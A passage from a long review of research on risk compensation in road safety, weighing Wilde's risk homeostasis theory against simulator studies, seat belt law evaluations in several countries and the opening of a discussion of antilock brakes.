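Hoyes and colleagues ran a larger experiment on overtaking. They recruited 70 people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60, and had each drive twice in a simulator for about ten minutes. In one session the cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 miles per hour, and in the other at 30 to 40. Oncoming cars went at the same speed in both sessions. Faster cars take longer to overtake, so drivers had less margin for error in the session at 30 to 40.

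Drivers hit other cars significantly less often in the second session, though they should have had more collisions if they had behaved the same way in both. They also pulled out less often when an oncoming car was in view, and abandoned fewer attempts to overtake. Hoyes and colleagues concluded that drivers had overcompensated for the added danger, and called the findings the clearest support so far for risk homeostasis.

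Other measurements went the opposite way. In the supposedly riskier session, people drove faster and followed the car in front more closely. Hoyes and colleagues suggest that people followed more closely because they were stuck behind another car. That is plausible, but it means that much of the drivers' behavior was a direct result of the traffic and not a response to risk.

The faster traffic may not have been more dangerous. A driver stuck behind a car doing 40 has less reason to overtake than one stuck behind a car doing 20, and drivers who overtake less will hit fewer cars. Hoyes and colleagues reply that people in their simulator keep overtaking as long as the car ahead is doing 40 or less, and that two people in a pilot study found the faster traffic more hazardous. They also found no significant difference in the total number of overtakes, but there were significantly fewer successful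 ones, and two people's opinions are weak evidence about which session was more dangerous.

The finding also supports Wilde less than it seems to. He predicts that losses will return to their old level, but here collisions fell well below it. Hoyes and colleagues can reconcile this with the theory because Wilde allows people to compensate too much or too little at first. They admit that any short-term finding could therefore have fitted the theory. Ten minutes of driving can't refute it or do much to confirm it.

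### Can anyone measure target risk?

Critics ask how the theory could ever be proved wrong. If a country widens its roads and accident losses don't change, Wilde can say that people compensated because their target risk hadn't changed. If losses fall by a third and stay down, he can say that their target risk fell. Unless someone measures the target separately, the formula A = R × H × N just defines R as the loss per hour on the road, so no accident data could disprove it.

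Wilde's best reply is that target risk depends on costs and benefits that researchers can observe. For example, when the economy is doing well, people gain more from travelling and should accept more risk. Wilde's *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* presents evidence that traffic deaths per head rose and fell with the economy in seven countries. He can therefore use the state of the economy to predict changes in target risk, rather than inferring them from the death rate.

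But economic growth also puts more people and goods on the road. In the formula, deaths could rise because H rose while R stayed the same. Wilde includes both the amount of driving and its riskiness in the risk people accept, so he can count the extra trips as support. But to show that drivers accept more danger in good times, he would need data on deaths or accidents per hour of driving.

A deeper problem is that Wilde's theory requires target risk to stay the same when cars and roads improve, but his definition gives no reason why it should. He defines target risk as the level at which a person expects the greatest net benefit. A better car changes that calculation, because the driver can now save more time for the same risk, or be safer without losing time. Some drivers might then prefer a lower risk.

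### Falling death rates

Wilde's theory concerns losses per hour and per head, so the large fall in deaths per kilometre doesn't refute it. The ILO Encyclopaedia claims that the accident rate per head showed no downward trend over the twentieth century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, which lower target risk.

That claim is hard to reconcile with American figures. Traffic deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, then by a further 18%, leaving them about 39% below their 1966 level. Unemployment could explain a few years of unusually low deaths, but it goes up and down, so it doesn't explain a decline that lasted decades very well.

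Wilde could still reply that A includes every kind of accident loss, so deaths alone don't measure it. Better hospitals, for example, could reduce deaths while crashes and injuries stayed as common as ever. This objection is reasonable, but Wilde himself uses deaths per head to argue that the economy controls target risk, so he can't dismiss the same figures when they fall.

Even a constant death rate per person wouldn't prove that people were holding it constant, since growing wealth could lead them to drive further while better cars and roads made each kilometre safer.

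### How would drivers know?

For accident losses to return to their old level, people must notice that the losses have changed. This is difficult when the risk is small. Suppose each person in a town of 50,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year. The town would average five deaths a year, and a measure that prevents a fifth of them would reduce the average to four. But the yearly number would often vary between three and seven by chance, so nobody in the town could tell from a few years of deaths that the roads had become safer.

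Wilde suggests that people also learn about accidents from the mass media. He argues that individual drivers' mistakes don't matter much unless they all err in the same direction, just as an imprecise thermometer doesn't change the average temperature of a house. That argument applies to errors that cancel out, but not to changes too small to notice. A thermostat that can't detect a one-degree drop will leave the room one degree colder, and drivers who can't detect a fall in deaths have no reason to respond by driving less carefully.

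Drivers do get quick feedback from skids, near misses and how well they can see the road. Players in Cownie's game and drivers in the simulators also saw the results of their choices almost at once. Hoyes and colleagues suggest that homeostasis takes months or years in real traffic only because feedback there is slow. If so, people should compensate most for changes they can feel, such as a wider lane, and least for protections they notice only in a crash, such as an energy-absorbing steering column.

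### The version that can be tested

According to Jackson, Wilde argued that nobody can accurately measure total accident losses in ordinary traffic, and that only experiments could reliably test the theory. That position is defensible, but it weakens his own case, because the Swedish switch and the national death rates are evidence from ordinary traffic.

Researchers can test the theory if, before a safety measure is introduced, they state how they will measure target risk without using accidents, how long people will need to notice the change, and which losses they will count. If target risk measured this way stays the same, but losses per hour are still lower at the end of that period than before the measure, the theory is wrong. Jackson's design meets much of this standard because the experimenter sets the penalties in advance, but it would need many more drivers and longer sessions.

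A narrower theory is that drivers keep the risk they feel roughly steady from minute to minute, as Taylor's measurements suggest. This is more plausible and easier to test. Researchers could make a road feel safer or more dangerous without changing how safe it is, then record how people drive. This narrower theory doesn't imply that accident losses return to their old level, because a device can save the life of a driver who has never noticed it.

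## The case that compensation is small or depends on the measure

Many protections have no effect that a driver can notice until there is a crash, and some of Wilde's critics conclude that people hardly compensate for them. *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* (O'Neill and Williams, 1998) ridiculed the idea that someone who buys a new car with airbags will drive it more recklessly until their risk of serious injury returns to its previous level. Airbags don't protect the car itself, so a reckless driver would still wreck it.

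This objection also bears on Peltzman's theory, because it implies that a safety device only slightly reduces the expected loss from driving fast. In the model used earlier to illustrate the theory, a driver who wants only to save time responds to a device that halves all harm by going 15% faster, and the offset is 74%. Suppose instead that injuries make up half of the driver's expected loss from crashes, and that repair bills and other costs make up the rest. A device that halves injuries then reduces the total expected loss by only a quarter. The driver goes 6% faster, injuries fall by 37%, and the offset is 26%.

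O'Neill and Williams also argue that drivers don't get the feedback that Wilde's thermostat would need. Wilde claims that American road deaths per head showed no trend between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. If drivers were deliberately keeping deaths per head constant, they had to adjust their care on each kilometre to match a huge increase in the distance they drove. O'Neill and Williams ask whether enough motorists studied the accident statistics each year to do this.

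Drivers can't learn much from their own injuries either. At one injury per 100,000 hours, the rate used earlier to illustrate Wilde's formula, someone who drives 300 hours a year would be injured about once in 333 years, or once in 667 years with a device that halves the risk. Near misses are far more common, but an airbag doesn't change how often they happen, so drivers can't learn from them that the car has become safer.

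Robertson's studies found no sign of riskier driving in regulated cars. He and the paediatrician Barry Pless opposed Wilde in the debate that Wilde and colleagues published. A critic can go further and argue that protection sometimes makes people more careful. For example, putting on a helmet may remind a cyclist that cycling can be dangerous.

The critics' evidence is stronger against a complete offset than against a partial one. Wilde mentions a study in which childproof caps did not reduce poisonings. O'Neill and Williams reply with an official American estimate that child-resistant packaging had saved more than 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs. If that estimate is right, parents did not cancel out the whole benefit. But some may have left bottles within reach because they trusted the caps, in which case the packaging saved fewer children than it could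 have.

O'Neill and Williams compare risk homeostasis to the belief that the earth is flat, but they accept that people sometimes respond to changes in risk. They think better brakes, headlights or handling may lead people to drive faster, because drivers can feel the difference. They find it inconceivable that so many different responses would combine to keep the rate of injury or death exactly the same.

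### Hedlund's four conditions

Vrolix summarises four conditions that Hedlund proposed for predicting whether people will compensate for a safety measure. People are unlikely to compensate for one if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if someone tightly controls what they do. The table applies these conditions to two changes to a car.

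| Condition | Energy-absorbing steering column | Better brakes |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is visible | No, it looks like any other column | Yes, the driver notices when braking hard |
| Its effect is felt | No, it does nothing until a crash | Yes, the car stops sooner |
| There is a motive to change | Yes, if the driver is in a hurry | Yes, if the driver is in a hurry |
| The person has room to change | Yes, on an open road | Yes, on an open road |

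Drivers should compensate for the brakes but not for the steering column, because all four conditions have to hold. The two devices differ only in the first two, since motive and room to compensate depend on the driver and the road.

*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* makes a similar distinction, though it presents Wilde's theory sympathetically. It accepts that better brakes lead people to drive faster, but says that shatterproof windscreens do not, because drivers don't notice them.

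Advertising can make drivers aware of a hidden device. A driver who has read that a car has an excellent crash rating may feel safer in it, and Hedlund counts changes in attitude and perceived risk among a measure's effects. Drivers could therefore compensate for a steering column advertised on television but not for the same column if the manufacturer never mentioned it.

Elvik, whose work Vrolix also summarises, gives another reason to expect less compensation for the steering column. Elvik expects people to adapt to a measure more readily if they had already adapted to the danger it removes. For example, drivers slow down on a narrow road, so they can speed up again when someone widens it. Few people ever slowed down because their steering column was rigid, so drivers have little specific caution to give up when they get a softer one. Peltzman could reply that a general fear of injury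 makes people slow down and that the new column should reduce that fear, but this would require drivers to know about the new column.

Elvik also expects people to adapt more when a measure makes a large difference to the road or the car. But large improvements are also the hardest to cancel, so they are not necessarily the most likely to fail.

Vrolix reports that Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries in a crash. Harless and Hoffer later found stronger support for compensation when drivers adopted studded snow tyres, or when weather or lighting changed the chance of a crash. The evidence that drivers compensate for injury-reducing measures was weaker or absent.

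In Klebelsberg's model, a measure improves safety if it makes people safer by more than it makes them feel safer. A safer steering column easily meets this condition because drivers don't notice the change. Clearing the view at a junction may not meet it if drivers become so confident that they approach much too fast.

Motives also differ between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that, in a year of national records from Israel, three car safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets overall. The association appeared only among people whose parking tickets suggested they were prone to breaking traffic rules. Safety systems may encourage speeding only in drivers already inclined to break rules, but rule-breakers who drive a lot or like fast cars may also buy cars with more safety systems.

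Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, also says that people need both a motive and the ability to change their behavior before they can compensate. Drivers can adapt to danger by changing their speed or by paying more attention. A speed camera can stop a driver from speeding up but not from daydreaming, so it leaves some room for compensation. Hedlund thinks most drivers have considerable freedom anyway, since the police don't enforce most traffic laws rigorously.

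The four conditions are more useful than a general claim that people do or don't compensate, but they don't predict the size of the offset. A measure could meet all four and lose 5% or 90% of its benefit. Researchers also have to judge whether a measure meets the conditions before they see the results. Otherwise they could explain any failure to compensate by saying that drivers must not have noticed the measure, just as Wilde can explain any fall in accidents by saying that target risk must have fallen.

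### What drivers might be holding constant

Hedlund's conditions concern when people compensate. Other theories try to explain how drivers choose their speed, and several of them don't assume that drivers aim for a target level of risk.

In the zero-risk theory of Näätänen and Summala, drivers normally feel no risk. *An Innovative Approach to Surveying the Geometry of Visibility Triangles*, a paper about railway crossings, reports that some experts think drivers are mostly unaware of the risks they take, while others think normal drivers always make choices they believe to be safe. Either way, drivers would seldom feel in danger. If they already feel no risk, an airbag can't make them feel less, so it gives them no reason to speed up. Better brakes, however, may allow a driver to go faster before becoming frightened.

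Fuller argued in 2005 that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving at a level they are comfortable with, slowing down when the road becomes demanding and speeding up when it becomes easy. In a later experiment, Fuller and two colleagues showed 40 people videos of roads at different speeds and asked how difficult it would be to drive each road at the speed shown. The difficulty ratings rose steadily with speed. But the viewers couldn't choose their speed, so the experiment doesn't show that people would use difficulty to decide how fast to drive.

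Drivers may also keep a safety margin measured in time, such as the time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver held the steering wheel still. Van Winsum and Godthelp tested this in a simulator in 1996. Drivers went up to 60% faster in gentle curves than in sharp ones, but their smallest time to line crossing increased by only 14%.

In these theories, as in Wilde's, drivers adjust to what they encounter. But a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash doesn't make the road easier to drive on or increase the time before the car leaves its lane. If drivers regulate difficulty or time, they should get the column's full safety benefit.

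### The Delft simulator study

*What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) compared three of these explanations in one experiment at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people aged 19 to 31 drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide on a road with four lane widths, from 3.6 metres down to 2.0 metres. The narrowest lane left 10 centimetres on each side of the car. Cones marked the edges of the lane, and the researchers asked the drivers to hit as few as possible.

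Each person drove the road three times, once at a fixed 90 kilometres per hour, once at a fixed 130, and once at any speed they liked. Melman and colleagues measured felt risk by galvanic skin response, as Taylor had. They measured difficulty by asking participants every 20 seconds how much effort the driving took, and they measured the safety margin by time to line crossing.

If drivers choose their speed to keep something constant, it should pass two tests:

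- It should stay about the same on every lane width when drivers choose their own speed.
- It should change with lane width and speed when drivers can't choose.

The second test matters because a measure unrelated to driving, such as a participant's shoe size, would pass the first. Taylor had acknowledged this weakness in his own study, where the skin response might have stayed constant because it had nothing to do with risk.

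When participants chose their own speed, they drove much faster on the wider lanes:

| Lane width | Average speed | Reported effort, 0 to 10 | Time to line crossing | Steering reversals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 92 km/h | 7.0 | 1.2 s | 0.79 |
| 2.4 m | 124 km/h | 3.8 | 2.2 s | 0.63 |
| 2.8 m | 135 km/h | 3.3 | 2.6 s | 0.63 |
| 3.6 m | 148 km/h | 2.3 | 3.0 s | 0.61 |

Effort and time to line crossing failed the first test, because drivers could have kept both steadier by going even faster on the wide lanes but didn't. Skin response failed the second test, because it was about the same on every lane width even when the researchers fixed the speed.

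Melman and colleagues combined the two tests in a single score. They used W, a statistic that is 1 when every participant's readings fall in the same order across the conditions and 0 when there is no agreement:

score = (W at 90 km/h + W at 130 km/h + W between the two speeds) / 3 − W at chosen speed

On a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation, skin response scored 0.01, effort 0.06 and time to line crossing 0.17. How often drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel scored highest, at 0.43, though none of the three theories had proposed this measure. People may therefore choose a speed at which they don't have to make too many steering corrections.

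That explanation needs more evidence. Wider lanes require fewer steering corrections and higher speeds require more, so the two effects could roughly cancel without drivers trying to keep steering constant. Participants also couldn't have kept the same time to line crossing on the widest lane as on the narrowest, because they would have had to drive at 350 to 800 kilometres per hour and the simulated car couldn't exceed 210. Drivers may care about time margins only until those margins are large enough.

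The skin response result weakens the idea that drivers keep felt risk steady from minute to minute, because that idea relied heavily on Taylor's measurements. It doesn't refute the idea, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and turning the wheel may have disturbed the sensors on participants' hands.

The study also shows that the size of an offset depends on what is measured. At a fixed 90 kilometres per hour, the widest lane gave drivers 3.7 seconds more before crossing a line than the narrowest. When drivers chose their own speed, the gain was only 1.7 seconds, so they used up about half of the added margin. But the share of time they spent outside the lane still fell from 15.6% on the narrowest lane to 0.3% on the widest. At a fixed 90, the share on the widest lane was 0.02%, so the offset by this measure was only about 2%. That figure does not account for how much more dangerous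 it is to leave the lane at higher speed, since a car at 148 kilometres per hour has about 2.6 times the energy of one at 92.

### What each view predicts

The theories make different predictions about four kinds of protection. A crash-survival device, such as an airbag, reduces injury without affecting how the car drives. A control device, such as better brakes, helps the driver avoid the crash. A worn device, such as a helmet, is obvious to the wearer but mostly doesn't make the activity easier. People who take a protective medicine know they are protected but can't feel its effect during the risky activity.

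Most of these theories concern driving, so some of the predictions extend their reasoning to other activities.

| View | Crash-survival device | Control device | Worn device | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | Some offset if drivers know about it | Some offset | Some offset | Some offset |
| Wilde | Complete offset in time | Complete offset in time | Complete offset in time | Complete offset in time |
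| O'Neill and Williams | None expected | Some, but not complete | Little | No clear prediction |
| Hedlund | Little, unless publicity makes people feel safer | Likely, given motive and room | Depends on whether wearers feel safer and want to change | Depends on whether users feel safer and want to change |
| Zero-risk theory | None | Some | Only among people who were afraid before | Only among people who were afraid before |
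| Constant difficulty or time margin | None | Some | None, unless it changes the task | None |

Control devices are a poor test of these views because every view predicts that drivers will respond to them. A lasting benefit from such a device can still be evidence against Wilde if target risk hasn't changed. Crash-survival devices are a better test. If drivers take more risks because of a device they know about but can't feel, this supports Peltzman or Wilde over the theories based on difficulty and time.

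Studies of protective medicines can test whether knowing about a protection is enough to change behaviour, because taking a pill makes no task easier. Rojas Castro and colleagues link risk compensation to a "risk equilibrium" that closely resembles Wilde's target risk. Someone trying to keep such an equilibrium could change their behaviour after taking the pill. If people reliably did so, a theory of task difficulty might still explain how they drive, but it couldn't explain risk compensation in general.

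## Seat belts: does surviving a crash more easily change how people drive?

Seat belts are a nearly ideal test of whether protection alone changes behaviour. A belt makes a crash less deadly but doesn't change how the car brakes, steers or accelerates, so if belted drivers go faster, it can't be because driving has become easier. Drivers also know when they have a belt on, so they can respond to it.

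Seat belts can prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents, according to an American government survey of laboratory evidence cited by Cohen and Einav in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, the usual American figure, belted people would have to crash 82% more often to lose the whole benefit.

Belt laws make it easier to test whether wearing a belt changes how people drive. A large part of the population starts wearing belts at about the same time, so researchers can compare driving and deaths before and after. Few people wore belts voluntarily, according to Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection*, and campaigns raised the number much less than laws did. In 1970, the Australian state of Victoria passed the first belt law in a place with many cars.

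### How new wearers drove

Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, studied drivers in Newfoundland, Canada, before and after a belt law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% of drivers there but didn't change in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Observers in both provinces recorded drivers' speed, whether they stopped at amber lights, how they turned left in front of oncoming traffic, and how closely they followed the car ahead.

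Driving in Newfoundland did not become riskier compared with Nova Scotia, which suggests that the new belt wearers had not become bolder. The only difference was that Newfoundland drivers became slower on four-lane expressways. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of what happens to deaths after seat belt laws.

This is strong evidence against a large change, because it comes from ordinary traffic and includes a comparison group. A small change could still have gone undetected. About 61% of Newfoundland's drivers started wearing belts, so if each had driven 1 kilometre per hour faster, the average speed would have risen by only 0.6 kilometres per hour.

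A Dutch experiment did find a change. In *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, Janssen (1994) investigated why the Dutch belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected. People who always wore belts and people who normally went without them drove an instrumented car along 105 kilometres of motorway. The non-wearers drove the route twice, once with a belt and once without. Janssen wanted the habitual wearers to do the same, but most refused to drive unbelted, as Levelt (1992) reports in *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers*, a Dutch commentary on the original reports.

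| Drivers | Average speed |
|---|---|
| Habitual wearers, belted | 109.4 km/h |
| Habitual non-wearers, unbelted | 111.1 km/h |
| Habitual non-wearers, belted | 112.3 km/h |

Putting on a belt therefore made non-wearers drive 1.2 kilometres per hour faster. If deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, this would increase them by about 4%, offsetting 5% of the belt's benefit. In the earlier model of a driver who wants only to save time, a device that removes 45% of the harm would raise speed by 13%, from 111 to about 125 kilometres per hour. The Dutch drivers sped up, as Peltzman would expect, but only by about a tenth as much as that model predicts.

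Some of the non-wearers then promised to start wearing a belt, and returned for three more tests over a year. They drove faster and followed other cars more closely than non-wearers who had made no promise. On a closed stretch of road, they also changed lanes at higher speed and stopped closer to an obstacle. The share of gaps shorter than half a second (about 15 metres at motorway speed) rose from 5.5% to 13.4% among the new wearers, while the comparison group ended at 6.7%.

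Reinhardt-Rutland (2001), in *Seat-belts and behavioural adaptation*, asked whether this adaptation might keep growing until the belt's benefit became doubtful. Janssen's results don't settle the question. By the last test, close following had more than doubled, but the differences in speed and in how late people braked for the obstacle had disappeared.

The groups were small, and behaviour varied much more in the comparison groups than among the new wearers. According to Levelt, Janssen acknowledged being unable to convert the changes into a figure for accident risk. The new wearers didn't report feeling any safer over the year, which is some evidence against risk compensation as the explanation.

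### Why the two studies disagree

Lund and Zador studied a whole population of drivers, while Janssen studied people who still went without a belt even though their country required one. In Newfoundland, most such people would have been among the 23% who ignored the new law. The Newfoundlanders who started wearing belts were more typical drivers and may have had less desire to go faster. Both results could be right if belts slightly embolden a minority who already like driving fast.

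The length of a study may also matter. Janssen tested the same people repeatedly for a year, while a comparison made soon after a law takes effect could miss a habit, such as following more closely, that takes months to develop. But Janssen's drivers knew they were in an experiment and had promised to wear a belt, which could have changed their driving in ways a law would not.

Janssen had already tested in the laboratory whether people can offset a safety gain. Participants at a computer repeatedly chose a driving speed for the coming "month". They lost money for time spent on the road and for accidents, which were more likely and more costly at higher speeds. After 100 rounds, Janssen halved the chance of an accident at any given speed. Participants he told about the change went back to their old level of risk almost at once. For those he didn't tell, the risk first fell by 40%, then returned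 to its old level over the next 200 rounds.

The complete offset in this game doesn't show that drivers offset the protection of a seat belt. Each choice stood for a month of driving, so participants had accidents much more often than drivers do on the road, and could learn from them. Levelt adds that a participant who only wanted to earn the most money would have chosen almost the same speeds as one who wanted to keep risk constant. The result therefore can't show that people have a target risk.

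### Riskier drivers buckle up last

A belt law can save fewer lives than forecast even if nobody changes how they drive, because the people who comply last may already have been the most dangerous drivers. This is usually called *selective recruitment*. In Janssen's first test, habitual wearers differed from non-wearers who were belted for the test on 21 of 39 measures of driving. Putting on a belt shifted only 10 of them in the risky direction. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) describes a similar difference on a freeway near Detroit, where drivers without belts followed other cars more closely and more often left gaps of a second or less.

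Suppose a law raises belt use from 30% to 80% of drivers, and a belt cuts a driver's chance of being killed by 45%. If all drivers are equally risky, their deaths fall by 26%. Now suppose that the 20% who still refuse to wear a belt have always been three times as likely as other unbelted drivers to die. Deaths then fall by only 18%. A researcher who expected 26% might conclude that riskier driving had cancelled almost a third of the benefit, even though nobody's driving had changed.

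Selective recruitment and risk compensation have different implications for policy. If the last people to comply are the most dangerous drivers, making them wear belts is especially worthwhile. In the example, persuading the final 20% would cut the remaining deaths by 26%, compared with 14% if they were no riskier than anyone else.

Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern in American data and didn't find it. Their estimates barely changed when they allowed for each further rise in belt use to save more lives once most people were already wearing belts. A study of American teenagers by Carpenter and Stehr, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory seat belt laws* (2008), found the opposite of selective recruitment, with belt laws having the largest effects on drinkers and others who were especially likely to crash. Selective recruitment is plausible among adults, given the behaviour of Dutch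 and Detroit drivers, but it may not explain the shortfall everywhere.

### Britain's law of 1983

In 1981, while the British government was considering a seat belt law, the geographer John Adams compared countries with and without such laws. He found no convincing evidence that the laws had reduced deaths, and suggested that some of the harm had shifted from drivers to other road users. But countries differ in their traffic, roads and other safety laws, so such a comparison can easily miss a real benefit or show one that doesn't exist.

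Britain made wearing seat belts compulsory in the front seats of cars and vans on 31 January 1983. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* estimates that the law prevented about 7,000 deaths and serious injuries in its first year, including around 500 deaths. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* concludes that deaths fell about as much as expected.

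The government then asked two statisticians, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent assessment that would include cyclists and pedestrians, as Hansard (1985) records. Their method, set out by Harvey and Durbin, in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, was to model monthly casualty figures and estimate how far each group's figures changed when the law came in. Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle* gives their results for deaths and serious injuries combined:

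| Road users | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Car drivers | down 23% |
| Drivers of light goods vehicles | down 20% |
| Rear-seat car passengers | up 3%, not statistically significant |
| Pedestrians | down 0.5%, not statistically significant |
| Cyclists | up 5%, not statistically significant |

Adams later objected that Britain had introduced new breath tests for alcohol at about the same time, so belts might not have caused the reductions. But breath tests don't easily explain why the large reductions occurred only among people the belt law covered. Fewer drunk drivers would mean fewer crashes, which should have protected rear-seat passengers and pedestrians too.

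Rear-seat passengers are also a good check on risk compensation, because they travelled in the same cars as the newly belted drivers but the law didn't require them to wear belts. If drivers had more crashes because they felt protected, casualties among their rear passengers should have risen. Even if the whole 3% rise in those casualties was real and due to riskier driving, the riskier driving would have offset about 9% of the belts' benefit to drivers. Drivers' casualties fell by 23%, and would have fallen by about 25% if they had not driven more riskily.

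The figures for cyclists were more disputed. In the House of Lords in December 1985, a peer blamed belted motorists for an 18.4% increase in deaths and serious injuries among cyclists. The Earl of Caithness, replying for the government, attributed the change to a long-term trend, according to Hansard. Car traffic was growing faster than other traffic, and lorries were moving to motorways and bypasses, so cars and vans were involved in a growing share of collisions with cyclists and pedestrians. Durbin and Harvey's 5% is more informative than the raw increase because they tried to allow for existing trends.

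The figures for deaths alone are less reassuring. Cohen and Einav list Harvey and Durbin's study among those that found a significant increase in deaths among people outside cars. In a later post, *Seat belts*, Adams points out that road deaths, excluding motorcyclists, had been falling steadily before the law, then levelled off and didn't drop below their 1983 level until 1991.

Adams's graph is weak evidence that drivers compensated for belts. If people had started driving more dangerously when they put on belts, deaths would have been higher from then on, but they could have kept falling from that level. Stopping the decline for eight years would take a change that continued to grow, and increasing traffic is a simpler explanation. The rise in deaths outside cars is harder to dismiss, and the American studies test it better because they cover many laws instead of one.

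### Deaths in the American states

New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and almost every other state followed over the next eleven years. Cohen and Einav compared belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Their main difficulty was that people may wear belts more in states where the roads are dangerous. Belt use would then be associated with more deaths even if belts prevented many. Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013) reports a similar pattern among occasional wearers, who are more likely to buckle up for trips on high-speed roads.

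Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two steps. They first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, such as weather and road quality. They then used only the part of the change in belt use that the new laws could explain. This second step works if rising deaths didn't lead states to pass the laws. Cohen and Einav argue that legislators mostly fought over individual rights and discriminatory policing, and that the timing depended on how full the legislative agenda was. They also found no significant link between earlier trends in deaths and when a state passed its law.

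The table shows how much the death rate per mile changed when belt use was 1% higher.

| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | up 0.11% | up 0.16% |
| Each state compared with itself | down 0.05% | down 0.12% |
| Only changes explained by laws | down 0.13% | down 0.04%, not statistically significant |

Once Cohen and Einav allowed for the reasons people wear seat belts, they no longer found that higher belt use went with more deaths among pedestrians and others whom belts don't protect. The simple comparison does show that link, which looks like powerful evidence for risk compensation. They think relying on that comparison probably explains why some earlier researchers accepted Peltzman's theory.

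Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official estimate of 5,536. If the official figure were the true expected benefit, the offset would be 46% to 73%. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the difference to the government's calculation, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than on roadside counts. They also found no significant link between belt use and the number of accidents in the 17 states where they had data, though police don't record every minor accident.

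One of Cohen and Einav's results doesn't fit the rest. In one version of their analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% after the law in states with primary enforcement, which lets the police stop a car just because someone isn't wearing a belt. The increase disappeared in another version, and they could not explain it. They doubt that belts caused it, because they found no such effect from belt use itself.

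A 2007 study by Houston and Richardson, using American data from 1985 to 2002, found that higher belt use went with fewer deaths among pedestrians and other people outside cars. Belts may have made drivers more careful, but states that campaign for belts may also campaign against speeding or drink-driving, which could explain the fewer deaths instead.

The most recent reassessment largely confirms Cohen and Einav's results. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022, published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024), Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and change over time. Laws with primary enforcement reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. Laws with secondary enforcement, under which the police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else,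 had weaker effects that depended on the method.

Most of their estimates show no clear change in deaths outside cars. The main exception came when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with more people. In three of four versions of that analysis, switching from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with significantly more deaths outside cars. The increase was about 9% in the version using the newest method. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, and the result should be taken more seriously than a single odd finding. However, two of the three are the same estimate with different margins of error, and the increase mostly disappeared when they applied the older method to the full period to 2019.

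Before the laws, average belt use was about 30%, and Cohen and Einav found that a law with primary enforcement raised it by 22 percentage points. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, such a law should cut deaths in cars by about 11%, somewhat more than the observed 5 to 9%. Riskier driving could explain the gap, but so could selective recruitment, or the fact that most of the laws covered only the front seats while the death figures include people in the back.

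### How much of the benefit could drivers have lost?

Seat belt data provide good evidence against a complete offset. About 5,000 people outside cars died on American roads each year in Cohen and Einav's data. Those deaths would have to rise by 30 to 60% to cancel out the 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year that higher belt use would save. The study's margins of error allow an increase of at most roughly 5 to 15%, or 250 to 750 deaths, depending on the version of the analysis.

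The benefit also doesn't fade over time, contrary to Wilde's theory. Using the newest method, Anderson and colleagues found that laws with primary enforcement cut deaths in cars by about 4% in their first year and by 8% after four years or more. These figures are for deaths per mile, so Wilde's theory could still hold if feeling safer led people to drive further, but he would need to show that it did.

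Drivers may still offset a small part of the benefit of seat belts. In the first test, Janssen's drivers gave up about 5% of it by driving faster, not counting the effect of following other cars more closely. The British figures for rear-seat passengers are compatible with a loss of about 9%. Statistics on deaths are too imprecise to distinguish losses of this size from zero. Peltzman may therefore be right that some drivers respond to protection they can't feel in the car's handling, but O'Neill and Williams are right that the response is far too small to cancel that protection.

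Even a response that adds very little to drivers' own risk could endanger people outside the car. If every American driver sped up as much as Janssen's non-wearers did when they first put on a belt, and pedestrian and cyclist deaths also rose with the fourth power of speed, about 200 more pedestrians and cyclists would die each year.

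## Antilock brakes: does better control get spent on faster or closer driving?

Unlike seat belts, antilock brakes change how a car handles, and drivers can feel the difference. When a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, ordinary brakes can lock the wheels, so the car slides and stops responding to the steering. An antilock system eases the brakes just enough to keep the wheels turning, so the driver can steer while braking hard and can usually stop in a shorter distance.

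According to Hedlund's conditions, drivers with a reason to hurry and room to do so should change how they drive when they have antilock brakes. They can use the better control to drive faster or follow the car in front more closely. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks expected drivers to use better brakes this way.

Antilock brakes do give drivers better control. Science Serving Society describes a 1988 test-track comparison of two otherwise similar cars, in which the one with antilock brakes stopped sooner and avoided obstacles better in five dangerous manoeuvres. In 1986, Langwieder predicted from German crash records that fitting every car with antilock brakes would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

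Drivers could easily cancel a benefit of that size. By the break-even rule, it would disappear if severe crashes became 11 to 18% more likely for other reasons. If such crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, driving 3 to 4% faster would be enough. Drivers would have to go about 16% faster to cancel the benefit of a seat belt that prevents 45% of deaths.

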